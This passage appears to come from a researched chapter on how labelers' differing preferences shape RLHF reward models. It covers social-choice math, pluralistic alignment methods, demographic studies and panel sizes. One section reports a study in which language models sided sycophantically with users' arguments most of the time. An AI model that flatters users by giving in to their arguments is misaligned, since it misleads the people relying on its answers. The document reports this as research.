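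Quality checks can remove such differences before anyone studies them. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign that a rater was unreliable, then inspected the flagged raters' work by hand. Without that inspection, a developer could easily mistake a sincere minority view for carelessness.

### Whether values or demographics predict judgments better

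In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a person would judge new items. A language model read some of the person's earlier judgments and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other judgments. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original judgments. Demographic details added little, except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology are informative.

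The researchers then sorted people into a few clusters, each with one shared description. In a subset of DICES with 160 raters from the United States and India, two clusters predicted judgments better than a split by country. One cluster's description mentioned high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's mentioned sensitivity to potential harm. When the researchers used four clusters, each had a similar mix of demographic groups. In data on hate speech and political opinions, four clusters did better than the most informative single demographic question, which was about religiosity in one case and ideology in the other.

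The clusters had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers assigned people to them based on their earlier judgments on the same kind of task. A person's past tolerance of rude replies should predict their current tolerance better than their country does. The result is still useful to developers, because recruiting by age, race and gender may produce a group that looks varied but contains very few people who are sensitive to harm.

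Davani and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. They sorted their raters into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty and equality, and compared agreement within each region and cluster to agreement with outsiders. Regions were generally more distinct than the moral clusters. In sub-Saharan Africa, agreement within the region was 1.36 times as high as agreement with outsiders. The most distinct moral cluster reached 1.46, but members of another cluster agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

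Much of the conflict between the two studies may come from their different measures of values. Someone's views of other rude comments are a more direct guide to their view of a new one than their answers to a questionnaire about loyalty. Davani and colleagues also covered 21 countries, so region could explain more of the disagreement among labelers.

A third study found hardly any difference between demographic groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected choices from 550 people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each dilemma. Americans, English participants and those of other nationalities all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, and differences by age and gender were mostly small.

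These are averages over many dilemmas, so two groups could both choose empathy 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. Similarly, race made little difference across all the DICES conversations but a large one in the conversation about lynching. Also, most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The study gives some reason to think that demographic groups have similar general tendencies, but it doesn't show that they would agree about a particular refund.

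### How one score represents a split

The reward model's formula for turning scores into probabilities is called the Bradley-Terry model. If reply A leads reply B by d points, the probability that a labeler chooses A is P = 1/(1 + e^−d). Training uses log loss, as behavior cloning does for language models, so if a share p of labelers choose A, the average loss is

−p × ln P − (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)

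This is smallest when P equals p, so the best lead is

d = ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from reply A and nothing from reply B, while 40% gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone chooses the reply that benefits them, then p = 0.6, and the reward model learns to score A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B. The model scores A higher because each comparison records only which reply a person preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

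The lead would also be 0.41 if every labeler were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time at random. The reward model can't distinguish a group of undecided people from two camps with firm, opposite preferences.

The last step of RLHF can then turn a modest lead into nearly uniform behavior. Let d be the reward gap between A and B, let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's earlier version, and suppose that version gave A and B equal probability. The policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/β)). With β = 1, it chooses A 60% of the time, the same as the labelers. With β = 0.1, it chooses A 98% of the time.

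Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models. They asked each of 25 language models for advice on every dilemma 20 times. On dilemmas that split people about evenly, the models on average gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time. The researchers told the models to commit to one option and didn't examine how companies had trained them, so RLHF is only one possible cause. They also don't argue that a model should copy the population's split, and a customer who asks the same question twice might reasonably expect the same answer.

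### How much benefit the majority's choice can lose

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, a decision rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's average benefit to that of the option the rule picks. In the example, the ratio is 4/0.6, or about 6.7. If the minority gained 1,000 from B instead of 10, the ratio would be about 667, but the labels would be the same. When people always choose what benefits them, the distortion has no upper limit.

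In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang analyzed the distortion of preference learning. They modeled each person's choices as noisy. People choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so their consistency gives some information about how much they care. Suppose each person in the example follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with benefits as the scores. A person who gains 1 from A chooses it 73% of the time, and a person who gains 10 from B almost always chooses B. Over the whole population, A wins only 44% of comparisons, so the learned score now favors B.

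When two replies have benefits between 0 and 10, the better reply can have at most about five times the average benefit of the winner. The limit arises because small gains count up to five times as much per unit as the largest ones. A small gain moves a person's chance of choosing a reply away from one half by about 1/4 per unit of benefit, while a gain of 10 moves it by almost 1/2, which is only 1/20 per unit. With benefits up to 100, the limit is about 50 times.

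Very strong preferences count for too little, because a person can't choose a reply more than 100% of the time. If a reply would cost one customer a month's rent and another ten dollars, both may reject it every time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the labeler's identity, the criterion the labeler used, or a circumstance such as income.

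One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. Most students gain a little, but some poorer students may never learn how they could pay for college.

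With more than two possible replies, the result can also depend on which other replies labelers compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that labelers prefer a reply to another. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any reply.

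Suppose the refund agent could send a brief refusal, an explained refusal, or a rambling version of the explained one. Sixty percent of labelers always prefer the shorter reply. The other 40% like the explained refusal best and the brief one least.

| Reply | Wins against the brief refusal | Wins against the explained refusal | Wins against the rambling refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
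| Explained refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The explained refusal gets the highest score, although 60% of labelers prefer the brief one. If the labelers had never seen the rambling version, the brief refusal would have won. Including a reply that nobody ranks first can therefore change the result.

Labelers can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely say they prefer the rambling refusal to the explained one, the explained refusal's average falls to 40%, the rambling refusal's rises to 50%, and the brief refusal wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers who want to influence the model may therefore have a reason to misreport. Hired labelers usually have little at stake, but customers who rate replies about their own refunds may have a lot.

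### Why adding minority labelers may not change the result

Suppose 100 raters judge the conversation about lynching, and White and Black raters call it unsafe at the rates Homan and colleagues found. If 10 raters are Black and 90 are White, about 39 will call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". Doubling the number of Black raters to 20 raises the count to 43, and the label is still "safe". The label becomes "unsafe" only when at least 42 raters are Black. The rates come from small groups, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the same arithmetic applies to any minority that can't change the majority label by itself.

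A reward model doesn't round each vote in this way, so its scores would shift a little as the team changed. That could matter in a close case. But if training then pushes the model toward the higher-scoring reply, a narrower lead for the same reply may hardly change what users see. **A more diverse group of labelers doesn't help a minority if training averages its views away.**

A varied team is still necessary, because a developer can't consider judgments that nobody collected. The developer also has to keep the individual labels, with a record of which ones came from the same person, and choose a training method that uses them.

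### Alternatives to a single average

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each reply, which requires no information about the labelers. A wide range is a sign that the labelers may disagree, but it doesn't show who they are or whether the task was merely unclear.

A developer can then choose replies cautiously. Suppose reply A is worth 2 points to 80% of people and −3 to the rest, while reply B is worth 0.8 to everyone. A has the higher average, 1.0, but a cautious developer would choose B. Each person in the minority avoids a loss of 3 points, and each person in the majority gives up 1.2.

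Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The predicted ranges revealed conflicts between the two criteria, even though the method had no information about which criterion each labeler had used. Scoring replies cautiously also made the reward model much less likely to prefer those that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These results are good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two sets of instructions, but conflicts between people's values may be harder to detect.

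Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's expected score. It needs enough labels to identify the groups and learn what each one prefers. A small group will usually have fewer labels, so its reward model will be less reliable, even though it may determine how the policy behaves for everyone.

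In the 60/40 example, this rule would choose A in some cases and B in others, because always choosing the same reply would leave one group with nothing. If the developer knows only which reply each group prefers, and counts each preference as equally strong, the rule chooses each reply half the time. If the developer also knows the size of the gains, the rule chooses A in 10 cases out of 11, because the minority gains so much from each B that it needs fewer of them to match the majority's total gain.

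In jury learning, introduced by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in 2022, a model learns to predict how individual labelers would judge a new item, and the developer decides whose judgments count by choosing which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. At the rates from the conversation about lynching, a jury of 10 White and 2 Black members would be expected to cast 5 of its 12 votes for "unsafe". A jury of 6 White and 6 Black members would be expected to cast about 6.4, enough to change the verdict to "unsafe".

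The table compares these rules in the 60/40 example.

| Rule | What the developer must know about people | Chance of choosing A | Average gain for the 60% | Average gain for the 40% | Average gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the higher single score | nothing beyond the choices | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Highest average benefit | how much each person gains | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
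| Worst-off group, preferences counted equally | who belongs to which group | 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Worst-off group, gains known | groups and the size of their gains | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Jury with most seats for the minority | how individual labelers judge | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The jury does as well as the highest-average rule here only because the minority has more at stake. If its members gained 1 instead of 10, giving them most of the seats would lower the average gain from 0.6 to 0.4. Protecting the worst-off group is also risky. If the developer counts preferences equally, a group of 1% gets the same weight as the other 99%, whether its members face serious harm or just have unusual taste.

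### The limits of simulated labelers

A jury's usefulness depends on how well it predicts what people think. When Sorensen and colleagues used their value descriptions to simulate a population of labelers, the simulation explained less than 20% of the variation in how much real labelers agreed from item to item. Part of the problem was that each item had only a few real labels, often about five, so the measure of actual agreement was rough.

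*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested a possibly cheaper alternative to human labelers, which is to prompt a language model to judge as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. The 23 models tested judged how intimate posts were, how offensive comments were and how polite emails were. Without a demographic profile, their judgments were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile moved the models toward the real judgments of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where profiles that combined two characteristics made it worse.

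A developer who fills minority seats with such simulations could therefore make the jury look more diverse while representing minorities less accurately. Sorensen and colleagues' method at least starts from judgments that a particular person made. To use it, a support desk would need each labeler to judge enough shared or similar tickets to show a pattern in their judgments, and would need to ask real people again when the agent meets a new kind of dispute.

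A single reward model can satisfy both sides of some disagreements if its input includes more information about the user. If students want different advice because their families have different incomes, the chatbot can ask about income, and developers can include the answer in the reward model's input during training. A refund agent could likewise ask whether a customer wants a short answer or a full explanation. Asking won't settle how far to trust a customer without a receipt, because the customer wants more trust but the shop bears the loss.

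## How the choice of labelers changes the trained model

Recording who gave each label is worthwhile only if different labelers would have produced a different model. The easiest evidence to collect comes from comparing models before and after human-feedback training, but companies change many other things between the two versions. A few experiments have changed only the labelers.

### Opinion surveys before and after feedback training

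Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine language models. Some of the models had learned only from internet text, while others had also trained on human feedback. For each question, the researchers compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of Americans who chose it. They scored the match as

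agreement = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers, and W is the average number of places along the scale that people's answers would have to move to match the model's. Suppose people split evenly between the first and second of four answers. A model that always picks the second scores 0.83, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0.17.

The table gives the average agreement for two OpenAI models.

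| Political group | davinci, no feedback training | text-davinci-003, feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The older model's answers matched those of very liberal and very conservative people about equally well. The later model's answers matched every group's less closely, and its score fell about twice as far for very conservative people as for very liberal ones. Scores fell for every group partly because the later model often put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden, and no group is that unanimous.

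The models with feedback training also matched educated and wealthy people best. That partly fits OpenAI's data on its labelers, since nearly 90% of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a voluntary survey had a degree. But 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and only 17% were American, so the political shift can't simply reflect the opinions of liberal American labelers. The labelers also followed OpenAI's instructions, and text-davinci-003 started from a different base model, so the comparison can't show how much of the change in the models' answers came from the labelers.

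Surveys may also be a poor guide to how current models behave in conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models on contested topics, such as gun access and the death penalty, both by asking for their opinions and by arguing with them. The median rate of sycophancy, or siding with what the user seems to believe, was 50.0% under direct questioning and 78.9% when the user presented arguments. Most models that gave steady answers to direct questions gave in during a debate, the exceptions being Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5. A refund agent could likewise give a sensible answer to a survey question about customers without receipts, but give in when such a customer argues.

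### The dispute over "delve"

Word choice may reflect labelers' tastes more directly. ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" became well known in 2024, and the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that it came from workers in Africa, where the word is more common in formal English. If he was right, a fairly small workforce changed how people around the world write, since "delve" also became more common in scientific papers.

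Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for support for this idea in a collection of texts from different varieties of English. They found no sign that "delve" and 20 other overused words were especially common in any variety, including Nigerian English. However, most varieties had only about a million words of text, too little to compare rare words reliably.

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of scientific abstracts. The base version used the verb "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the version with further training, including training on human preferences, used it 124.9 times. They then recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with more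 words like "underscore" than the other. After the researchers removed careless participants, the rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Even a preference that small could matter. By the formulas in the previous section, a reward model that learned it exactly would score the favored version 0.096 higher. With β = 0.1, a model that initially chose both versions equally often would then choose the favored one 72% of the time.

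The evidence for the preference is weaker than it first appears. The main test treated 4,039 ratings as independent, but each person rated up to 20 pairs. The results of a second analysis that accounted for this imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50%, which would mean no preference. The study also had no comparison group from Europe or North America. Even if the preference is real, it may have nothing to do with where the participants live. Juzek and Ward suggest that labelers may be young and favor words that were already becoming more common, or that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If skimming is the cause, replacing the labelers would help only if the new ones read more carefully.

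### Training the same models on different people's ratings

The most direct evidence comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender from a model with no safety training. Each person rated five replies on a 5-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters gave conflicting ratings to 85% of the prompt-reply pairs.

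The groups' ratings differed modestly. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if a woman had a 50% chance of doing so, a man would have about a 45% chance. If a White participant had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, a Black participant would have a 59% chance. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

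The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings from one group at a time. They compared 549 women with 510 men, 587 people on the liberal side with 208 on the conservative side, and 748 White participants with 138 Black participants. Both groups in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so the comparison by race used at most 690 ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

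Ali and colleagues also varied the method by converting the ratings to a simpler scale, merging them in different ways, and training with two different algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's replies to the same prompt against one another. The table shows how much each choice changed the result.

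| Choice | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| 5-point or yes/no scale | toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or only the majority's | toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | toxicity | 0.139 |
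| DPO or GRPO | emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Models trained on the ratings of women, liberals and White participants had lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness than models trained on the ratings of the comparison groups. Choosing between women's and men's ratings affected toxicity less than any of the technical choices did, and the difference was small compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings. The choice of group had a larger relative effect on emotional awareness, nearly matching the effect of the choice of algorithm and exceeding half the 0.083 total effect of training on everyone's ratings.

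One weakness of these figures is that GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85%, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models tend to judge text the way White and college-educated people do. If GPT-4o-mini shares that tendency, its scores would favor a model trained on White participants' ratings, whether or not Black users would find that model more emotionally aware.

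The study also didn't compare two random groups of the same size. Each participant rated five replies drawn at random, so the groups mostly judged different replies. Any two sets of 690 ratings would produce somewhat different models. The effects were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. Their consistency suggests that the data in each set made a difference, but it can't show that another 138 Black participants would have had the same effect.

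The experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion Ali and colleagues draw from the majority-vote result, that developers should preserve disagreement. Averaging each reply's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). An average also hides disagreement, but unlike a majority vote, it changes when a minority strongly objects. Keeping only the replies on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, probably in large part because that left only about 15% of the pairs.

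### What a reward model gets from its base model

Developers normally build a reward model by training a language model further on people's choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the result comes from the original language model. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

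In an earlier study with this method, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "freedom". Christian and colleagues used 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever". When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models generally ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. The base models had the same difference before preference training.

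The researchers also trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Larger datasets reduced it further, and with roughly 100,000 comparisons it mostly disappeared. But reward models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the others with that many. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

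The base model influences the final result in another way too. With the usual penalty for drifting, the ideal outcome of RLHF gives each reply a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

The first factor is the starting model, and the reward in the second factor comes from a reward model that may be built on the same base model. If labelers' choices only partly correct the reward model, the base model's tendencies can therefore affect the trained model through both factors.

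Labelers still matter. Ratings from different groups moved the seven models Ali and colleagues trained in consistent directions, even though the models had different bases. But changing the labelers may have less effect than a developer expects, especially with little data. The number of judgments needed is also more of an obstacle than the number of people. At one minute each, 100,000 comparisons take about 1,670 hours, or a little over eight weeks for five full-time labelers.

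Christian and colleagues tested mainly one-word answers, and the reward models they trained themselves had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that a refund agent built on Gemma would be kinder to customers than one built on Llama. However, when the researchers compared larger Llama and Gemma models directly, without reward models, the difference between "love" and "freedom" generally grew with size, so it is probably not limited to small models.

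### Labelers can choose only among the replies they see

Labelers also have limited influence if all the replies they compare are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests, such as travel or writing advice. The researchers had selected replies that differed along two dimensions used in international surveys of values: from traditional and religious to secular values, and from "survival" values, meaning physical and economic security, to self-expression.

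People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies nearly all fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of the participants had preferences in the range the models covered. The main analysis excluded cases where a participant chose an ordinary reply from Llama, which may somewhat overstate how far people are from the models. Still, the result broadly agrees with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that models reflect some people's views much better than others', and extends it to newer models and more countries.

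Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from a model in the usual way. Only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If someone asks for help with a bereavement and all four replies are secular, a religious labeler can pick the gentlest one, but the data won't show that she wanted a mention of faith. Hiring more religious labelers doesn't change the share of sets in which they could express that preference.

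A simple remedy is to ask one model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the shares to 60% and 53%. To test whether this variety helped in training, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose replies according to one value at a time, then trained models on its choices. With ordinary replies, even those drawn from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately varied replies, they did so about 70–90% of the time. The judge's standard stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the replies.

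The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

If every candidate reply from a store's refund agent is a polite refusal, labelers can influence only the agent's tone. Their choices can show whether they think the customer deserves a credit only if at least one candidate offers it.

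### Asking the public for principles

Companies have also tried to widen the group that writes a model's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region, used the online tool Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

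Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the team kept statements with broad support in both. One way to measure this is to multiply the shares of each group that agree. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36. Requiring support from both groups protects a minority better than counting votes, but it also removes the questions that most divide the public. For example, the final list omitted rival statements about whether the AI should put the common good or individual liberty first.

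The public's principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. They put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do instead of what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each set of principles, using the same method. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The models' answers to the opinion survey from Santurkar and colleagues also reflected similar political views.

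This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the two models differed mainly in their principles. It shows that a different set of principles can reduce bias without obvious drawbacks. It doesn't show that a thousand people were necessary, since one person could have written a principle about impartiality. The lack of a political difference could mean that much of a model's political leaning comes from its base model, as Christian and colleagues' results might suggest, or that principles acceptable to both groups had little political content.

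In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible replies to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The participants' views mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they differed. It declined to allow more political content tailored to individuals, and postponed a change that would let adults request sexual content. OpenAI reported changes to the document but no before-and-after test of a model, so the effect on what users see is unclear.

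### The company still chooses the questions

One objection is that these exercises leave the company in charge. Anthropic and its partner wrote the first statements, removed ones they considered unsuitable, and merged similar ones before training. OpenAI chose both the questions and the candidate replies, which limits what people can express, as Zhang and colleagues showed. Each company also decided what to do with the result. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle, about respect for disability rights, from the public experiment.

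Chalkidis found that companies document fairly well how they use preference data in training, but say little about how they select prompts or filter the answers, and rarely explain which goal takes priority when two conflict. In ordinary labeling, too, a company could recruit a perfectly representative group and still determine much of the outcome by leaving out the questions on which people would disagree with it.

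The public's input still has value. If participants are there to provide evidence, in Coyne's sense, the company may weigh their views and reject some, as long as it doesn't present the result as the public's decision. Anthropic and OpenAI published the data from their exercises, so outsiders can check what the companies left out. A company would make a stronger commitment by letting an outside body choose the questions and agreeing before the vote which results it will adopt.

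### Personal settings

Another approach is to let each user adjust the model, so that fewer disagreements have to be settled the same way for everyone. ChatGPT users have been able to write standing instructions since 2023 and choose among preset personalities since 2025. This works well for settings such as length and bluntness, because one user's choice doesn't leave another worse off.

Settings work only if the model can follow them accurately. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a particular group, most matched the group's opinions modestly better, but the groups they had represented poorly were still represented poorly. Newer models are probably better at this. Learning an individual's preferences from examples also takes data. Half the contributors to Community Alignment completed at least 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, an earlier dataset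 of the same kind. A personalized model may also tell users what they want to hear, which Santurkar and colleagues warn could deepen political polarization.

Personal settings are less suitable when a reply affects someone other than the user. Many of the prompts in Ali and colleagues' study were insulting questions about women. A man who sees nothing toxic in the replies could choose a permissive setting, which wouldn't protect a female colleague he sends them to.

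Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 letting users personalize a model only within limits set by governments and the model's providers. For the refund agent, the customer might choose the tone, the store would set the size of the goodwill credit, and the law would prohibit deceiving either of them. Labelers' judgments would still shape how the agent behaves when a customer has chosen nothing and how it interprets the limits in unclear cases.

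## How many people are enough to stand for a population

When a customer hasn't chosen any settings, the refund agent uses its labelers' preferences. If the store wants those preferences to match its customers' on average, the number of customers hardly affects how many labelers it needs. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points whether it represents a million customers or a hundred million. Several factors matter more, including how many labels come from the same person, how small a group the store wants to include, and how it finds its labelers.

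### What a thousand labels from one person are worth

Someone who accepts one blunt refusal will probably accept the next one too. Her second label therefore says less about the population than a first label from a stranger would. Let ρ be the correlation between two labels from the same person. It is 0 if one label is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if they always match. When L labelers give m labels each, the labels are worth

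effective sample size = Lm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent labels that would estimate the population's average as well as the labels actually collected. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the formula for a single group of correlated labels, such as those from one person. If the group has m labels and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each label shares some of its variation with the other m − 1. Averaging over L separate people then divides the variance by L.

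The table uses ρ = 0.05 as an illustration. At that value, if labelers accept half of all refusals on average, their individual acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The last column gives the margin of error for a share near 50%.

| Labelers | Labels from each | Total labels | Effective sample size | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 276 | 5.9 |
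| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 672 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 785 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 6,723 | 1.2 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 27,586 | 0.6 |

As m grows, the effective sample size rises toward a limit of L/ρ. For 40 people and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 800, and they reach half of it after 19 labels each. The limit would be 4,000 if ρ were 0.01 and 200 if ρ were 0.2. Lee found almost no correlation in a large public collection of chatbot comparisons, but he grouped the judgments by prompt rather than by person, so his result doesn't show which value is realistic here.

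The limit becomes a problem when the difference to be detected is small. By Lee's rule of thumb, if people prefer one of two models with probability 0.5 + δ, a standard test needs about 2.63/δ² independent judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 56% preference takes about 731, and 40 people could supply the equivalent of that with about 200 labels each. A 55% preference takes about 1,052, which is above the limit of 800 for 40 people, however many labels they each give. 80 people could supply enough with 37 labels each.

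When some people contribute more than others, the limit falls further, because the equivalent number of equal contributors replaces L. Anthropic's 324 red-teaming workers were equivalent to at most about 77 equal contributors, so at ρ = 0.05 their limit would be about 1,540 instead of 6,480.

The other 39,215 labels from a team of 40 are still useful. With them, the team can cover 40,000 different tickets, and the model can learn how tickets differ, though not how people outside the team differ from those in it.

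### The chance of missing a small group

A small group may have a lot at stake even if it barely affects the population's average. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 40 people has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of including none of its members. It takes a random sample of 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

One member can't speak for the whole group, though. The store would need about 910 people for a 95% chance of including at least five members. To estimate within 10 percentage points what share of the group finds a reply insulting, it would need about 96 members, and a random sample would need roughly 9,600 people to include that many. It would be much cheaper to recruit 96 members directly and give their answers a combined weight of 1% in the overall average.

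Direct recruitment works only if the store knows which groups to look for. Ebadian and Micha (2025) point out in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations. Quotas for a few traits can also miss people who combine them in an unusual way. In their example, a panel with joint quotas for gender and race and separate quotas for income may still include no high-income Black women.

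Covering twenty small groups takes only about twice as many people as covering one. Suppose each group is a separate 1% of the population. A random sample of 299 people has about a 95% chance of including someone from any given group, but only about a 36% chance of including someone from all twenty. With about 600 people, the chance of including all twenty rises to 95%.

### How large a random panel has to be

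Similar slow growth appears in research on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people decide on a public question. Ireland's assembly on abortion and other issues, for example, had about 100 members.

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) places people and options in an abstract space, where people prefer options closer to them. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. The paper then compares that option's total distance from the whole population with the smallest total any option could achieve.

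Even with a panel of one randomly chosen customer, the expected average distance from customers to the chosen option is at most three times the lowest possible. Suppose option B has the lowest average distance, and the chosen customer, Ann, picks her own favorite, F. Another customer's distance to F is at most his distance to B, plus Ann's distance to B, plus Ann's distance to F. Ann is at least as close to F as to B, so that sum is at most his distance to B plus twice hers. Averaged over all customers in both positions, this is three times the average distance to B.

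To bring the expected cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that a random panel of about

(12.5/ε²) × ln(144M/ε)

people is enough, where M is the number of options. The table gives the sizes from their proof.

| Expected cost, compared with the lowest possible | Panel size for 10 options | Panel size for 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| at most double | 93 | 150 |
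| at most 50% higher | 399 | 630 |
| at most 10% higher | about 12,000 | about 17,700 |

A hundred times as many options require only about 50–60% more people, but cutting the permitted error to a fifth requires about thirty times as many. These sizes are upper limits on the number of people needed, and much smaller panels may work as well. Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that every method of selecting the panel requires this kind of growth in the hardest cases, but their lower limit is more than 3,600 times smaller than the upper one. The theorem is therefore more useful for estimating how the required panel size grows than for deciding how many people to hire.

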